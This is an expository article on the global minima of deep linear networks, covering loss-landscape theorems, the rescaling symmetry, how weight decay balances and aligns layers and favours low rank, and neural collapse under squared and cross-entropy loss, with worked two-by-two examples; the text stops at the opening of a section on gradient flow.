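# Global minima of deep linear networks: balanced layers, whitening in the first layer and aligned layers in between

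## Deep linear networks and why they have infinitely many global minima

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions, the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the whole network computes a linear map. A single layer could compute the same map, so deep linear networks have little practical use as predictors. Researchers study them because training them is far more complicated than the maps they compute. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) lists features that deep linear networks share with practical ones: a non-convex error surface, more weights than the task needs, and nonlinear behaviour during training. Linear algebra is still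 enough to analyse them.

Because of the surplus of weights, infinitely many settings of the layers compute the same map and reach the same lowest error, but they differ in what the hidden layers, those between input and output, compute. Training ends at one of these settings, and the overall error doesn't determine which. Baldi and Hornik (1989) already suggested in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that linear units might deserve study more for their internal representation of the data than for the overall map.

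### The model and its notation

A network with D layers has weight matrices W_1, ..., W_D and turns an input vector x into the output W_D ... W_1 x. The single matrix M = W_D ... W_1 is the end-to-end map. The width of a layer is the number of values it produces. Suppose that the data follow

y = V x + ε,

where V is the target map and ε is label noise, a random error with mean zero that is independent of the input. Training tries to lower the squared loss

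L = E ||M x − y||²,

where E stands for the average over the data and ||·||² for the sum of squared entries. Gradient descent does this by moving the weights a small distance against the gradient of the loss; the step size is η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few random examples at each step, which makes the steps noisy.

Two covariance matrices describe the data. With inputs of mean zero, Σx = E[x x^T] holds the variances of the input components on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere (the superscript T marks the transpose), and Σε = E[ε ε^T] does the same for the label noise. A small example, with semicolons between the rows of each matrix, will serve throughout:

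Σx = [5 4; 4 5], V = [1 1; 2 −2], Σε = [1 0; 0 1].

The two inputs mostly rise and fall together. The first output is their sum x1 + x2, the second is twice their difference, and each output has noise of variance 1.

The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a product L S R. L and R are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and S has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. The diagonal entries, called singular values, are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. The matrix maps each input direction, a row of R, to the matching output direction, a column of L, and stretches it by the corresponding singular value. In the example, V maps the difference direction (1, −1)/√2 to the second output with a stretch of 2√2, about 2.83, and the sum direction (1, 1)/√2 to the first output with a stretch of √2, about 1.41.

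Whitening is a linear change of the input that makes its components uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The matrix Σx^(1/2) is the symmetric, positive definite matrix whose square is Σx, here [2 1; 1 2]. Its inverse, Σx^(-1/2) = (1/3)[2 −1; −1 2], whitens the input, because the covariance of Σx^(-1/2) x is the identity matrix. Other matrices also whiten the input, since white data stay white when rotated.

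One more matrix combines target, inputs and noise:

V' = Σε^(1/2) V Σx^(1/2), with singular value decomposition V' = L S R.

In the example, V' = [3 3; 2 −2], with singular values 3√2 (about 4.24) for the sum direction and 2√2 (about 2.83) for the difference direction. This reverses the order in V, which stretches the difference direction more, because V' also accounts for the inputs varying nine times as much along the sum direction.

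### The best end-to-end map, with and without a narrow layer

Substituting y = V x + ε into the loss leaves two terms, because the noise is independent of the input and the cross term averages to zero:

L = tr[(M − V) Σx (M − V)^T] + tr Σε.

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is never negative, and if Σx is invertible, it is zero only at M = V. The second term does not depend on the weights, so no linear map can bring the loss below it; in the example it is 2. Setting the gradient with respect to M to zero gives the same optimum in the form M = E[y x^T] Σx^(-1), which is ordinary least-squares regression. On a finite sample, the averages are taken over that sample, and the regression estimate replaces V.

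A narrow layer changes the answer. If some layer has only k units, the product M has rank at most k, so its outputs vary in at most k independent directions. Write N = M Σx^(1/2). The loss above the floor is then ||N − V Σx^(1/2)||², and the problem is to find the matrix of rank k closest to V Σx^(1/2). By the Eckart–Young theorem, the solution retains the k largest singular values and sets the others to zero. Undoing the substitution gives

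M = U U^T V,

where the columns of U are the k leading output directions of V Σx^(1/2). They are also the leading eigenvectors of V Σx V^T, the covariance of the noise-free part of the output. The best narrow network thus performs the full regression and then projects the result onto the output directions with the most predictable variance.

In the example, V Σx V^T = [18 0; 0 8]. A network with one hidden unit minimizes the loss by predicting only the sum. Leaving out the difference adds 8 to the loss, bringing it to 10. Leaving out the sum instead would add 18, even though V has its larger singular value for the difference. Label noise doesn't affect this choice, since Σε enters only the floor. When the targets are the inputs themselves, V is the identity and the procedure reduces to principal component analysis, which compresses data by keeping the directions of greatest variance.

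### No bad local minima, but two kinds of saddle

Gradient descent adjusts the layers rather than M directly, and the loss is no longer convex as a function of the layers. It could therefore have spurious local minima, points where no small change to the layers lowers the loss even though a lower loss exists elsewhere. Baldi and Hornik were the first to prove that it has none, for two layers.

They first fix W_2, which makes the loss convex in W_1. The best W_1 then makes the end-to-end map equal to the regression map V followed by a projection onto the outputs that W_2 can produce. For W_2 to be optimal too, this projection must commute with V Σx V^T, so its range must be spanned by eigenvectors of that matrix. Every critical point (where the gradient is zero) therefore corresponds to a choice of eigenvectors. With n inputs, n outputs and p hidden units, there are "n choose p" choices of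 full rank. The leading p eigenvectors give the global minimum, and all the other choices give saddle points, where the loss decreases in some directions and increases in others. All critical points of lower rank are also saddle points. The proof assumes that Σx is invertible and that V Σx V^T has full rank and distinct eigenvalues. In a related conference paper, Baldi added that saddle points with lower loss have fewer directions in which the loss decreases.

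Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features also hold with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this for any depth and any widths in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*. The assumptions are close to the earlier ones: the input covariance and the input–output covariance have full rank, there are no more outputs than inputs, and the eigenvalues are distinct. Every local minimum is then global and every other critical point is a saddle.

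Depth does change the saddles, though, even in networks with one weight per layer. With two layers and the loss (1 − w1 w2)², the loss near the origin is roughly 1 − 2 w1 w2, which falls at second order when both weights grow together. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has eigenvalues 2 and −2 there, and the negative one corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves downward. With three layers, the loss near the origin is roughly 1 − 2 w1 w2 w3, so all second derivatives vanish at the origin and the loss decreases only at third order. A saddle is called strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and non-strict otherwise. Kawaguchi proved that two-layer networks have only strict saddles and that every deeper network has some non-strict ones.

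Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, completed the classification under the same assumptions (and with at least as many examples as inputs). Each critical point again belongs to a set of eigenvectors, and its loss is the loss of the zero map minus the eigenvalues in that set. For the two-by-two example, with all hidden layers at least two units wide, the possibilities are these:

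| Output directions in use | End-to-end map | Loss | Two layers | Three or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | [1 1; 2 −2] | 2 | global minimum | global minimum |
| first only | [1 1; 0 0] | 10 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
| second only | [0 0; 2 −2] | 20 | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| none | [0 0; 0 0] | 28 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |

The saddle in the third row is always strict because rotating the projection towards the stronger output lowers the loss at second order. In the second and fourth rows, the map is the best one of rank r, so only a higher rank can improve it. A second-order change can raise the rank only if two layers change at once and the new signal can pass through the remaining layers.

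Achour and colleagues turn this into a test. The layers form a loop, closed by the input–output covariance, and removing two layers leaves two stretches of the loop. If the matrix product along either stretch has rank exactly r, that stretch cannot carry a new direction, and changing the two removed layers cannot lower the loss at second order. A saddle in the second or fourth row is non-strict exactly when this holds for every pair of layers. Three layers of rank r are enough, because at least one remains after any two are removed. In the three-layer scalar network, the origin passes the test and is non-strict, while the point w1 = w2 = 0, w3 = 1 fails it and is strict.

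The difference between strict and non-strict saddles affects training time. Achour and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks with the optimiser Adam, starting at a distance from a saddle of about a tenth of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly but spent many epochs (passes through the data) on a plateau around the non-strict ones. Someone looking only at the loss curve could mistake such a plateau for the end of training. The experiment is an illustration on random data in one architecture. However, Achour and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier convergence proof to show that gradient descent meets no non-strict saddle in sufficiently wide networks with a standard random initialisation.

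Later work has mostly weakened the assumptions. *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* (Zhu, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) proves that two-layer networks have no spurious minima and only strict saddles for any targets, assuming only that the input components are linearly independent. For networks of any depth, *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) proves under the same condition on the inputs that there are no spurious minima, and shows that a descending path connects every saddle to a global minimum.

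Their main tool is the thalweg, a geographer's word for the line along the bottom of a valley. The "critical thalweg" contains every end-to-end map that is the best possible for the output directions it uses, which means the regression map followed by any orthogonal projection. It includes the end-to-end maps of all critical points and of the stretches of valley floor between them. If ρ is the size of the predictions relative to the targets and θ is the angle between the two, the loss is proportional to 1 − 2ρ cos θ + ρ², and the thalweg lies on the curve ρ = cos θ, where the size is optimal for the angle.

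In 50 runs of gradient descent on two-layer networks with 200 hidden units, Lejay and colleagues found that training soon came close to the thalweg, or valley floor, and then descended along it more slowly, without stopping at a saddle. The targets in these runs were slightly noisy copies of the inputs, so this evidence covers a narrower case than the theorem about the thalweg's shape. The thalweg is a set of end-to-end maps, and Lejay and colleagues say that finding a closed formula for all the critical weight matrices that produce those maps is still an open problem.

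For the global minima alone there is such a formula, and it shows how many of them there are.

### One map, a continuum of weights

Take any two-layer network and any invertible matrix C of the right size. Then

(W_2 C^(-1)) (C W_1) = W_2 W_1.

The invertible matrix C changes what the hidden layer computes, and C^(-1) undoes the change before the output, so the end-to-end map and the loss stay the same. This invariance is called the rescaling symmetry, although C can also rotate, shear and mix the hidden units. A deeper network allows a separate invertible matrix at each hidden layer.

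Three factorisations of the example map V = [1 1; 2 −2] show what is at stake:

- W_1 = V and W_2 = the identity. The hidden layer already contains the noise-free outputs.
- W_1 = the identity and W_2 = V. The hidden layer is a copy of the input.
- W_1 = Σx^(-1/2) and W_2 = V Σx^(1/2) = [3 3; 2 −2]. The hidden layer contains the whitened input.

For the input (1, 1), the hidden activities of the three networks are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3) respectively, and all three output (2, 0). They are all global minima with loss 2, so the loss does not distinguish the network that whitens from the other two.

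Baldi and Hornik noticed this non-uniqueness. At one particular choice of C, each hidden unit of their network computes one principal component. They expected gradient descent to end instead at a C that looks random, which would explain why earlier simulations had spread the work evenly over the hidden units and why the link to principal component analysis had gone unnoticed. They could not predict C more precisely from the theory of the landscape.

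Wendin and Altafini show that, when the input and hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, no global minimum is isolated, and the set of global minima is unbounded, with dimension at least the sum of the squared hidden widths. One of their examples has 11 inputs, four hidden layers of 6 units and 4 outputs, which makes 198 weights. The weights must reproduce the 44 entries of the optimal map, which leaves 154 dimensions in which they can vary without changing the loss. The rescaling symmetry alone accounts for 4 × 36 = 144 of these.

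The rest comes from unused dimensions in the hidden layers, as the formula of Achour and colleagues shows. Up to invertible matrices between the layers, every global minimum has one standard form. The first layer computes the regression outputs along the leading directions, the middle layers copy them, and the last layer maps them back to the output space. The layers may also contain blocks of arbitrary weights in the unused hidden directions, whose signals never reach the output.

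### The smallest case

For a two-layer network with one weight per layer and an input and target of 1, the loss is (1 − w1 w2)². Lejay and colleagues open with this example because one can draw it. The derivatives are −2(1 − w1 w2) w2 and −2(1 − w1 w2) w1. Both are zero only at the origin, which is the strict saddle described above, and wherever w1 w2 = 1. The equation w1 w2 = 1 describes a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Every point on it is a global minimum, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01).

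Gradient descent with very small steps ends at a point that depends on the start, because it leaves w1² − w2² unchanged. Other influences prefer particular points of the hyperbola. Three of them matter most for deep linear networks:

- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds a multiple of w1² + w2² to the loss.
- Sharpness, the curvature of the loss at a minimum as measured by the trace of the Hessian, is 2(w1² + w2²).
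- Gradient fluctuation, the average squared size of the noisy gradients that SGD follows, is 4σ²(w1² + w2²) for single examples with unit-variance inputs and label noise of variance σ².

The size of the weights, the sharpness of the minimum and the gradient noise are all multiples of w1² + w2². On the hyperbola w1w2 = 1, this sum equals (w1 − w2)² + 2, so it is smallest where the two weights are equal, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its value is 2 at those points and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). In the scalar network, minimizing any of the three therefore gives |w1| = |w2|, which can make them seem like the same principle.

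When the inputs are correlated or the noise differs between outputs, weight decay, sharpness and gradient fluctuation can be smallest at quite different factorisations of the same map. This doesn't show in the scalar case, where a covariance is a single number that multiplies the whole expression without moving its minimum. Matrix covariances do not factor out in this way. In a two-layer network, weight decay counts every weight equally, regardless of the data. Sharpness weights the first layer by the input covariance Σx, because an error in a weight matters more when its input varies more. Gradient fluctuation also weights the first layer by Σx, and it weights the last layer by the noise covariance Σε.

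### Two meanings of "global minimum"

In the theorems above, a global minimum is any setting of the layers with the lowest possible squared loss. The phrase can also mean the minimum of the loss together with a second criterion. This criterion may be a term in the objective, such as weight decay, which also shrinks the end-to-end map a little, or it may only break ties, such as by choosing the flattest of the settings that fit equally well.

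Zhu and colleagues offer a clean example of a criterion that breaks ties. To simplify their analysis of two-layer networks they add a multiple of

||W_2^T W_2 − W_1 X X^T W_1^T||²

to the loss, where the columns of X are the training inputs. The lowest value of the objective stays exactly what it was, but most of the old minima no longer attain it. Even with scalar weights the survivors depend on the data: if the squared inputs add up to 4, the extra term vanishes where |w2| = 2|w1|, and the point that weight decay favours is no longer among them.

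Many claims about the solutions of deep linear networks use the second meaning without mentioning it. Examples are that neighbouring layers are balanced (W_(i+1)^T W_(i+1) = W_i W_i^T, so they have the same non-zero singular values), that the first layer whitens the input, and that the middle layers are orthogonal up to a scale factor. These claims do not hold for all minima of the plain loss, and a single badly chosen C is enough to refute each of them. They can hold only for minima selected by a further criterion or by training, and different criteria may select different minima.

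## Weight decay gives every layer the same singular values

With D layers, weight decay adds λ(||W_1||² + ... + ||W_D||²) to the loss. If λ is tiny, the penalty hardly changes the end-to-end map, but the network ends up with a factorisation of this map that has the least total squared norm. With one weight per layer, all the weights again have the same size, because w1² + ... + wD² is at least D |w1 ... wD|^(2/D), with equality only when the weights are equal in size. For matrices, the same rule holds for each singular value separately.

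### The factorisation of least norm

Fix the end-to-end map M and consider the first two layers. The rescaling symmetry allows any invertible matrix C between them. Take C = I + tA, where I is the identity, A is any square matrix and t is small. To first order, the total squared norm changes by

2t tr[A (W_1 W_1^T − W_2^T W_2)].

If the bracket is not zero, some choice of A lowers the total. A factorisation of least norm must therefore satisfy W_2^T W_2 = W_1 W_1^T. The same argument applies to every other pair of neighbouring layers, so the layers of such a factorisation are balanced.

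Balance determines the singular values. For two layers, M^T M = W_1^T W_2^T W_2 W_1 = (W_1^T W_1)², and repeating the substitution for D layers gives

M^T M = (W_1^T W_1)^D.

If M has singular values s, the first layer has singular values s^(1/D). Every other layer has the same singular values because the layers are balanced. Each layer therefore has squared norm Σ s^(2/D), and the total over all layers is D Σ s^(2/D). Every balanced factorisation has this total, so all of them are optimal.

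The layers are also aligned. The eigenvectors of W_i W_i^T are the output directions of layer i, those of W_(i+1)^T W_(i+1) are the input directions of the next layer, and balance makes the two matrices equal. With M = L S R and square hidden layers, the solutions are

W_1 = Q_1 S^(1/D) R, W_i = Q_i S^(1/D) Q_(i−1)^T, W_D = L S^(1/D) Q_(D−1)^T,

where the Q_i are arbitrary orthogonal matrices. Weight decay removes the freedom to stretch and shear the hidden layers but leaves the freedom to rotate them.

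A two-layer network that computes V = [1 1; 2 −2], whose singular values are 2.83 and 1.41, has a total squared norm of at least 2(2.83 + 1.41) = 8.49. The layers W_1 = [1.19 −1.19; 0.84 0.84] and W_2 = [0 1.19; 1.68 0] attain this minimum. The two factorisations in which one layer is the identity have a total squared norm of 12. The whitening factorisation, with W_1 = Σx^(-1/2), has 27.1, and optimally rescaling its two layers reduces this only to 10.7.

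None of this requires λ to be small. The layers at any global minimum of the penalised loss must be a least-norm factorisation of their product, because otherwise replacing them with one would lower the penalty without changing the fit. For the loss ||M − V||², which corresponds to white inputs, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) prove in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* that the layers are aligned and share their singular values at every critical point, including the saddles. If layer i has its own decay strength λ_i, its singular values are proportional to 1/√λ_i.

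Gradient flow from a small initialisation produces nearly the same balance without weight decay. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) shows that the noise of SGD instead equalises the layers' gradient noise, and that with weight decay the solution lies between equal gradient noise and equal norms.

### Why the penalty favours low rank more strongly in deeper networks

A deep linear network with weight decay is equivalent to a single matrix M with the penalty λD Σ s^(2/D) on its singular values s. For one layer, this is the ordinary sum of squared weights. For two layers, it is proportional to the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. For more layers, *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) describes it as a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, which is not convex.

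As D grows, s^(2/D) approaches 1 for every positive s, however small, and remains 0 for s = 0. The sum therefore comes closer and closer to counting the non-zero singular values, which is the rank. To see how fast this happens, spread a fixed sum of squares F² evenly over r singular values. Each equals F/√r, and the sum becomes

Σ s^(2/D) = F^(2/D) r^(1−1/D).

With one layer, the rank doesn't affect the weight decay penalty. With two layers, using four directions instead of one doubles the penalty. The factor is 2.8 with four layers and 3.5 with ten, and it approaches 4 as the number of layers grows.

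Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, explain the same effect in terms of signal size. If a layer has norm 1 divided evenly over r directions, its nonzero singular values are all 1/√r, and the product of D such aligned layers has norm r^(−(D−1)/2). For four layers, this norm is 0.037 with nine directions and 0.35 with two, so the low-rank network produces almost ten times the output with the same amount of weight.

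The preference matters only when λ is large enough to distort the map that best fits the data, or when many maps fit the data equally well.

### The representation moves gradually from input to output

Let h_i(x) = W_i ... W_1 x be the activity of layer i. The inner products between the activities for different inputs form the representation kernel, which doesn't change when the hidden layer rotates. Balance gives it directly, because (W_i ... W_1)^T (W_i ... W_1) = (W_1^T W_1)^i. In the limit of weak decay, where M = V,

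h_i(x1)^T h_i(x2) = x1^T (V^T V)^(i/D) x2.

At i = 0 this is the inner product of the inputs, and at i = D it is that of the outputs. The layers in between follow a geometric progression. In the example, V^T V = [5 −3; −3 5], with eigenvalue 2 for the sum direction and 8 for the difference. With three layers, the squared stretch from the input to each layer and the resulting variance of the signals are as follows:

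| | Squared stretch, sum | Squared stretch, difference | Variance, sum | Variance, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 11.3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 1.59 | 4 | 14.3 | 4 |
| Output | 2 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

The two variances would be equal in a white layer. None of the layers comes close, because the input covariance Σx doesn't appear in the formula. A balanced first layer whitens the inputs only if (V^T V)^(1/D) happens to be proportional to Σx^(-1). In networks trained with weight decay alone, the hidden layers reflect the input information relevant to the task, and the input statistics influence them only through the end-to-end map.

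### Stronger decay and the jump to zero

When λ is not negligible, the penalty also shrinks the map. With white inputs, the problem separates into one scalar problem per singular value. The inner product tr(V^T M) is at most the sum of the products of the ordered singular values, by von Neumann's trace inequality, and it reaches this bound when M has the same singular directions as V. The best M therefore keeps the directions of V, and each singular value v of V has its own shrunken counterpart s, which minimizes

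(s − v)² + Dλ s^(2/D).

Where the best s is positive, the derivative is zero, so v − s = λ s^(2/D − 1). With two layers the right-hand side is λ, so every singular value drops by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ. With three or more layers, the reduction is smaller for larger singular values.

Take three layers and v = 1. The objective is (s − 1)² + 3λ s^(2/3), and the condition becomes λ = (1 − s) s^(1/3). The value s = 0 competes with this solution, because the objective is 1 there whatever the value of λ. Substituting the condition into the objective and setting it equal to 1 gives

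(1 − s)² + 3s(1 − s) = 1, or s(1 − 2s) = 0.

The two solutions tie at s = 1/2, where λ = (1/2)^(4/3), about 0.397. For larger λ, zero is better, so the best s is never between 0 and 1/2. With two layers, the objective is (s − 1)² + 2λs and the best s is 1 − λ, which declines smoothly to zero at λ = 1.

| λ | Best s, two layers | Best s, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
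| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

With D layers, the value just before the jump is (D − 2)/(D − 1) of the target, which is 2/3 for four layers and 8/9 for ten. A very deep network therefore either reproduces a direction almost completely or drops it.

Different directions disappear at different values of λ. For three layers, the threshold is λ = (v/2)^(4/3). If the inputs in the running example were white, the weaker direction would disappear at λ = 0.63 and the stronger one at λ = 1.59. Between these values, the best network has rank one, although its hidden layers are wide enough for both directions.

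### A bad minimum at the origin

The maximum of (1 − s) s^(1/3) is 0.472, at s = 1/4. Between the tie at λ = 0.397 and λ = 0.472, the objective still has a non-zero local minimum, but it is worse than zero. Above 0.472, zero is the only minimum.

When λ is below 0.397, zero is instead the inferior local minimum. With three equal weights w, the objective is (w³ − 1)² + 3λw². Near the origin this is approximately 1 + 3λw² − 2w³, and the quadratic penalty outweighs the cubic gain. The barrier between the two minima is at the smaller positive solution of w(1 − w³) = λ, which is about 0.10 for λ = 0.1 and 0.31 for λ = 0.3. Gradient descent with small steps from equal weights below the barrier shrinks them to zero.

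Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, show this in a much more general setting. They solve networks with a single output, inputs with any covariance, a separate decay strength for each layer, and random factors of mean 1 multiplying the hidden units, as in dropout. In their solution, every hidden layer passes on a single direction and divides the signal equally among its units, up to sign. The noise removes the rotational freedom that weight decay leaves, because the output varies least when the noisy units contribute equally.

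For one hidden layer without noise, the end-to-end map is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the coefficients. The map is E[xy]^T (Σx + (γ_w/||u||²) I)^(-1), where γ_w is the first layer's weight decay and u is the last layer's weights, so the strength of the penalty depends on the norm of u. Ziyin and colleagues give the solution up to one number, the overall scale, which must be found from a polynomial equation with no general closed-form solution.

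They do give an exact condition for such a network to learn anything. With decay γ_u on the last layer, the global minimum is non-zero exactly when

||E[xy]||² > γ_u γ_w.

A single hidden unit shows where this comes from. Near the origin, the part of the objective that depends on its output weight u and input weights w is

−2u w^T E[xy] + γ_u u² + γ_w ||w||².

All three terms are second order, so neither learning nor decay automatically dominates near the origin. If w points along E[xy], the expression can become negative exactly when the stated condition holds. The condition does not depend on the width or the hidden noise, and it depends on the input covariance only through E[xy]. When it holds, the origin is a saddle, so a network with one hidden layer has no bad minimum there.

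With two or more hidden layers, the learning term is at least third order, so the Hessian at the origin contains only the positive contribution of the decay. The origin is then always a local minimum, however strong the signal and however weak the decay. For these networks and general inputs, Ziyin and colleagues have only sufficient conditions for the global minimum to be non-zero. One of their conditions, for a non-zero solution merely to exist, becomes exponentially harder to satisfy with depth when the hidden units are noisy. The required squared signal grows by a factor of 1 + σ²/d per layer, where σ² is the noise variance and d the width. This growth is slow in wide networks. For example, it is 1% per layer when σ² = 1 and d = 100.

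In a small test on synthetic tasks, nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained from a standard initialisation, stayed at the zero solution when the input–output covariance was weak. Linear regression still found the signal in those cases.

Chen and colleagues classify the critical points for matrices. With two layers and weight decay, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. With three or more, there can be spurious local minima of several ranks. If λ is small, keeping only the leading few singular directions of the target gives such a minimum, because adding another direction requires crossing a barrier in the loss. Keeping a weaker direction while leaving out a stronger one gives a strict saddle. Non-strict saddles occur only at particular values of λ, where the non-zero minimum of some direction merges with its barrier and disappears. For three layers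 and a target of 1, this happens at λ = 0.472. For almost all values of λ, weight decay therefore removes the non-strict saddles of the plain loss but can introduce spurious local minima.

### What weight decay makes unique

The three-layer scalar problem has two best values of s only at the tie, λ = 0.397. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, show that, likewise, for matrices with a given depth and decay strength, the best end-to-end map is unique unless some singular value of the target lies exactly at the threshold for the jump. With three layers this threshold is v = 2λ^(3/4), which equals 1 at λ = 0.397. If one singular value of the target has this size, the best map can either keep that direction at half strength or drop it, since both choices give the same objective value.

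Requiring a singular value to equal a particular number imposes an equation on the entries of the matrix, so the exceptional targets form a set of measure zero. A target drawn from a continuous distribution therefore avoids them with probability one. Two-layer networks have no exceptional targets, because the penalised problem in M is strictly convex.

The norms of the layers are also unique. All global minima have the same objective value, so if they have the same map, they have the same fit and the same total penalty. Balance divides this penalty equally between the layers. The weights can still rotate from layer to layer, but the representation kernels are the same at every minimum because the best map determines them.

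Kamber and Parhi's theorem applies directly to linear networks only when the inputs are white. They study matrix factorisation, which they call equivalent to training a linear network when the input covariance has full rank. This holds for the plain loss, but with correlated inputs the conversion absorbs Σx^(1/2) into the first layer and so changes its weight decay. The uniqueness result also covers only global minima, and with three or more layers gradient descent can stop at minima that are not global. To check the threshold numerically on three- and four-layer factorisations of random matrices, they had to search extensively over training settings at each decay strength.

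### Equal singular values and neural collapse

A scaled isometry rotates or reflects the directions in use and multiplies them all by the same number. Balanced layers are generally not scaled isometries. In the example, each of three balanced layers stretches the difference direction by 1.41 and the sum direction by 1.12. Since W_1^T W_1 = (M^T M)^(1/D), the layers are scaled isometries exactly when all non-zero singular values of the end-to-end map are equal. Every layer then has the same kernel up to a factor, apart from directions that the map ignores, so the gradual change of the representation also disappears.

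Classification with equally large classes provides a natural target with this property. Trained classifiers often show a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, list its four features:

- The last hidden layer represents all training examples of a class by the same vector, the class mean.
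- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles between them. For three classes they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. In general the arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- The weight vectors of the final classifier point in the same directions as the class means.
- The classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

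Dang and colleagues study this in the unconstrained features model, where the features entering the last linear layers are free parameters with their own weight decay, on the assumption that the earlier layers can produce any features. The matrix of features is in effect the first layer of a deep linear network in which each training example has its own input unit.

With K classes, n examples of each and squared loss, the target matrix has a 1 for the correct class of each example and 0 elsewhere. Its K singular values all equal √n. Weight decay shrinks them all to the same value s, so every layer is a scaled isometry on the directions in use. If the network has no bias (a constant added to the outputs), the class means are orthogonal and equally long. If the last layer has an unpenalised bias, the bias accounts for the average label, which leaves K − 1 equal singular values, and the class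 means form the simplex frame. Dang and colleagues prove this for any depth, if the layers are wide enough and the decay is below a threshold. Above that threshold, all weights are zero. For three factors, their threshold equals the tie (v/2)^(4/3), with v = √n, once the constants in the two objectives are matched.

When classes differ in size and the network has no bias, class k contributes the singular value √n_k, so the singular values are no longer all equal. The class means stay orthogonal but differ in length, and classes that are too small for the decay strength have mean zero. Dang and colleagues confirmed both patterns on the image dataset CIFAR-10, using a nonlinear network followed by up to nine linear layers for balanced classes and up to six for unbalanced ones. They tuned the training to reach the global minimum, so the experiments show that the predicted solution is attainable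 but not how often ordinary training finds it.

### Under cross-entropy, collapse stops being optimal with depth

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy rather than squared loss. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and it depends only on how far the output for that class exceeds the others. Many end-to-end maps can make this difference large, so the preference for low rank can influence which of them the network learns.

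Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, compare collapse with a simple rival. For an even number of classes, arrange them in pairs. The output is 1 for the correct class, −1 for its partner and 0 for all others. The correct class leads its partner by 2 and the rest by 1. A collapsed network of the same scale leads every other class by 1, so the rival fits at least as well. For one example per class, collapse uses K − 1 singular values of 1, while the rival uses K/2 singular values of 2. The relevant costs are the sums of s^(2/D), counting the free features as one of the D factors:

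| Factors D | 4 classes: collapse / rival | 6 classes: collapse / rival | 10 classes: collapse / rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 6 | 9 / 10 |
| 3 | 3 / 3.17 | 5 / 4.76 | 9 / 7.94 |
| 4 | 3 / 2.83 | 5 / 4.24 | 9 / 7.07 |

Garrod and Keating's theorem states that no collapsed solution is a global minimum with three factors and at least six classes, or with four or more factors and at least four classes. The rival solution first beats the collapsed one at these same thresholds. With two factors, collapse remains optimal.

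The theorem contradicts an appendix of Dang and colleagues, which states that every global minimum under cross-entropy collapses, whatever the depth. That claim is false because the table includes a network that fits at least as well as the collapsed one with smaller weights, and so has a lower objective. Their result for squared loss is unaffected, because squared loss prescribes the outputs exactly and any departure from the K equal singular values raises the objective.

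Low-rank solutions also occur in practice. Garrod and Keating trained linear layers with weight decay on top of a residual network, using the ten-class image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The outputs had four non-negligible singular values for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, whereas neural collapse would give nine. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli had already found in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) that, for nonlinear layers, collapse stops being optimal beyond two layers or two classes.

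Garrod and Keating give two reasons why researchers still observe collapse so often. First, they prove that for weak decay some collapsed solutions have no direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, as the layers become wider, the set of weights that produce a collapsed solution gains dimensions faster than the set for any solution of lower rank. In their simulations, collapse became more frequent with greater width and with weaker decay. The second reason is heuristic, because a larger set of solutions need not attract more training runs.

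Collapse can fail to be globally optimal even without weight decay. In that case, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, because larger weights always make correct predictions more confident. Garrod and colleagues use an earlier result that gradient flow then approaches, in direction, a critical point of the problem of minimizing the layers' total squared norm while keeping each correct class's score at least 1 above the others. The numbers in the table apply unchanged to this least-norm problem, so collapse is not the global optimum for the same numbers of classes and factors, but it remains a local one.

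They also identify the optimum for very large depth within a family of symmetric solutions. It has rank two, and the class means are equally spaced on a circle. With ten classes, neighbouring means are 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees under collapse. The low-rank network's larger outputs compensate for the narrow angles and lower the training loss, but Garrod and colleagues suggest that they may make the network generalise less well. In simulations with ten classes, the effective rank of the outputs fell as depth increased. Width again has the opposite effect, as sufficiently wide layers move early training from a random start towards collapse.

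## Gradient flow keeps the balance that initialisation sets

Weight decay balances the layers whatever their initial weights. Training without weight decay can also end with balanced layers, but only if they were balanced, or very small, at initialisation.

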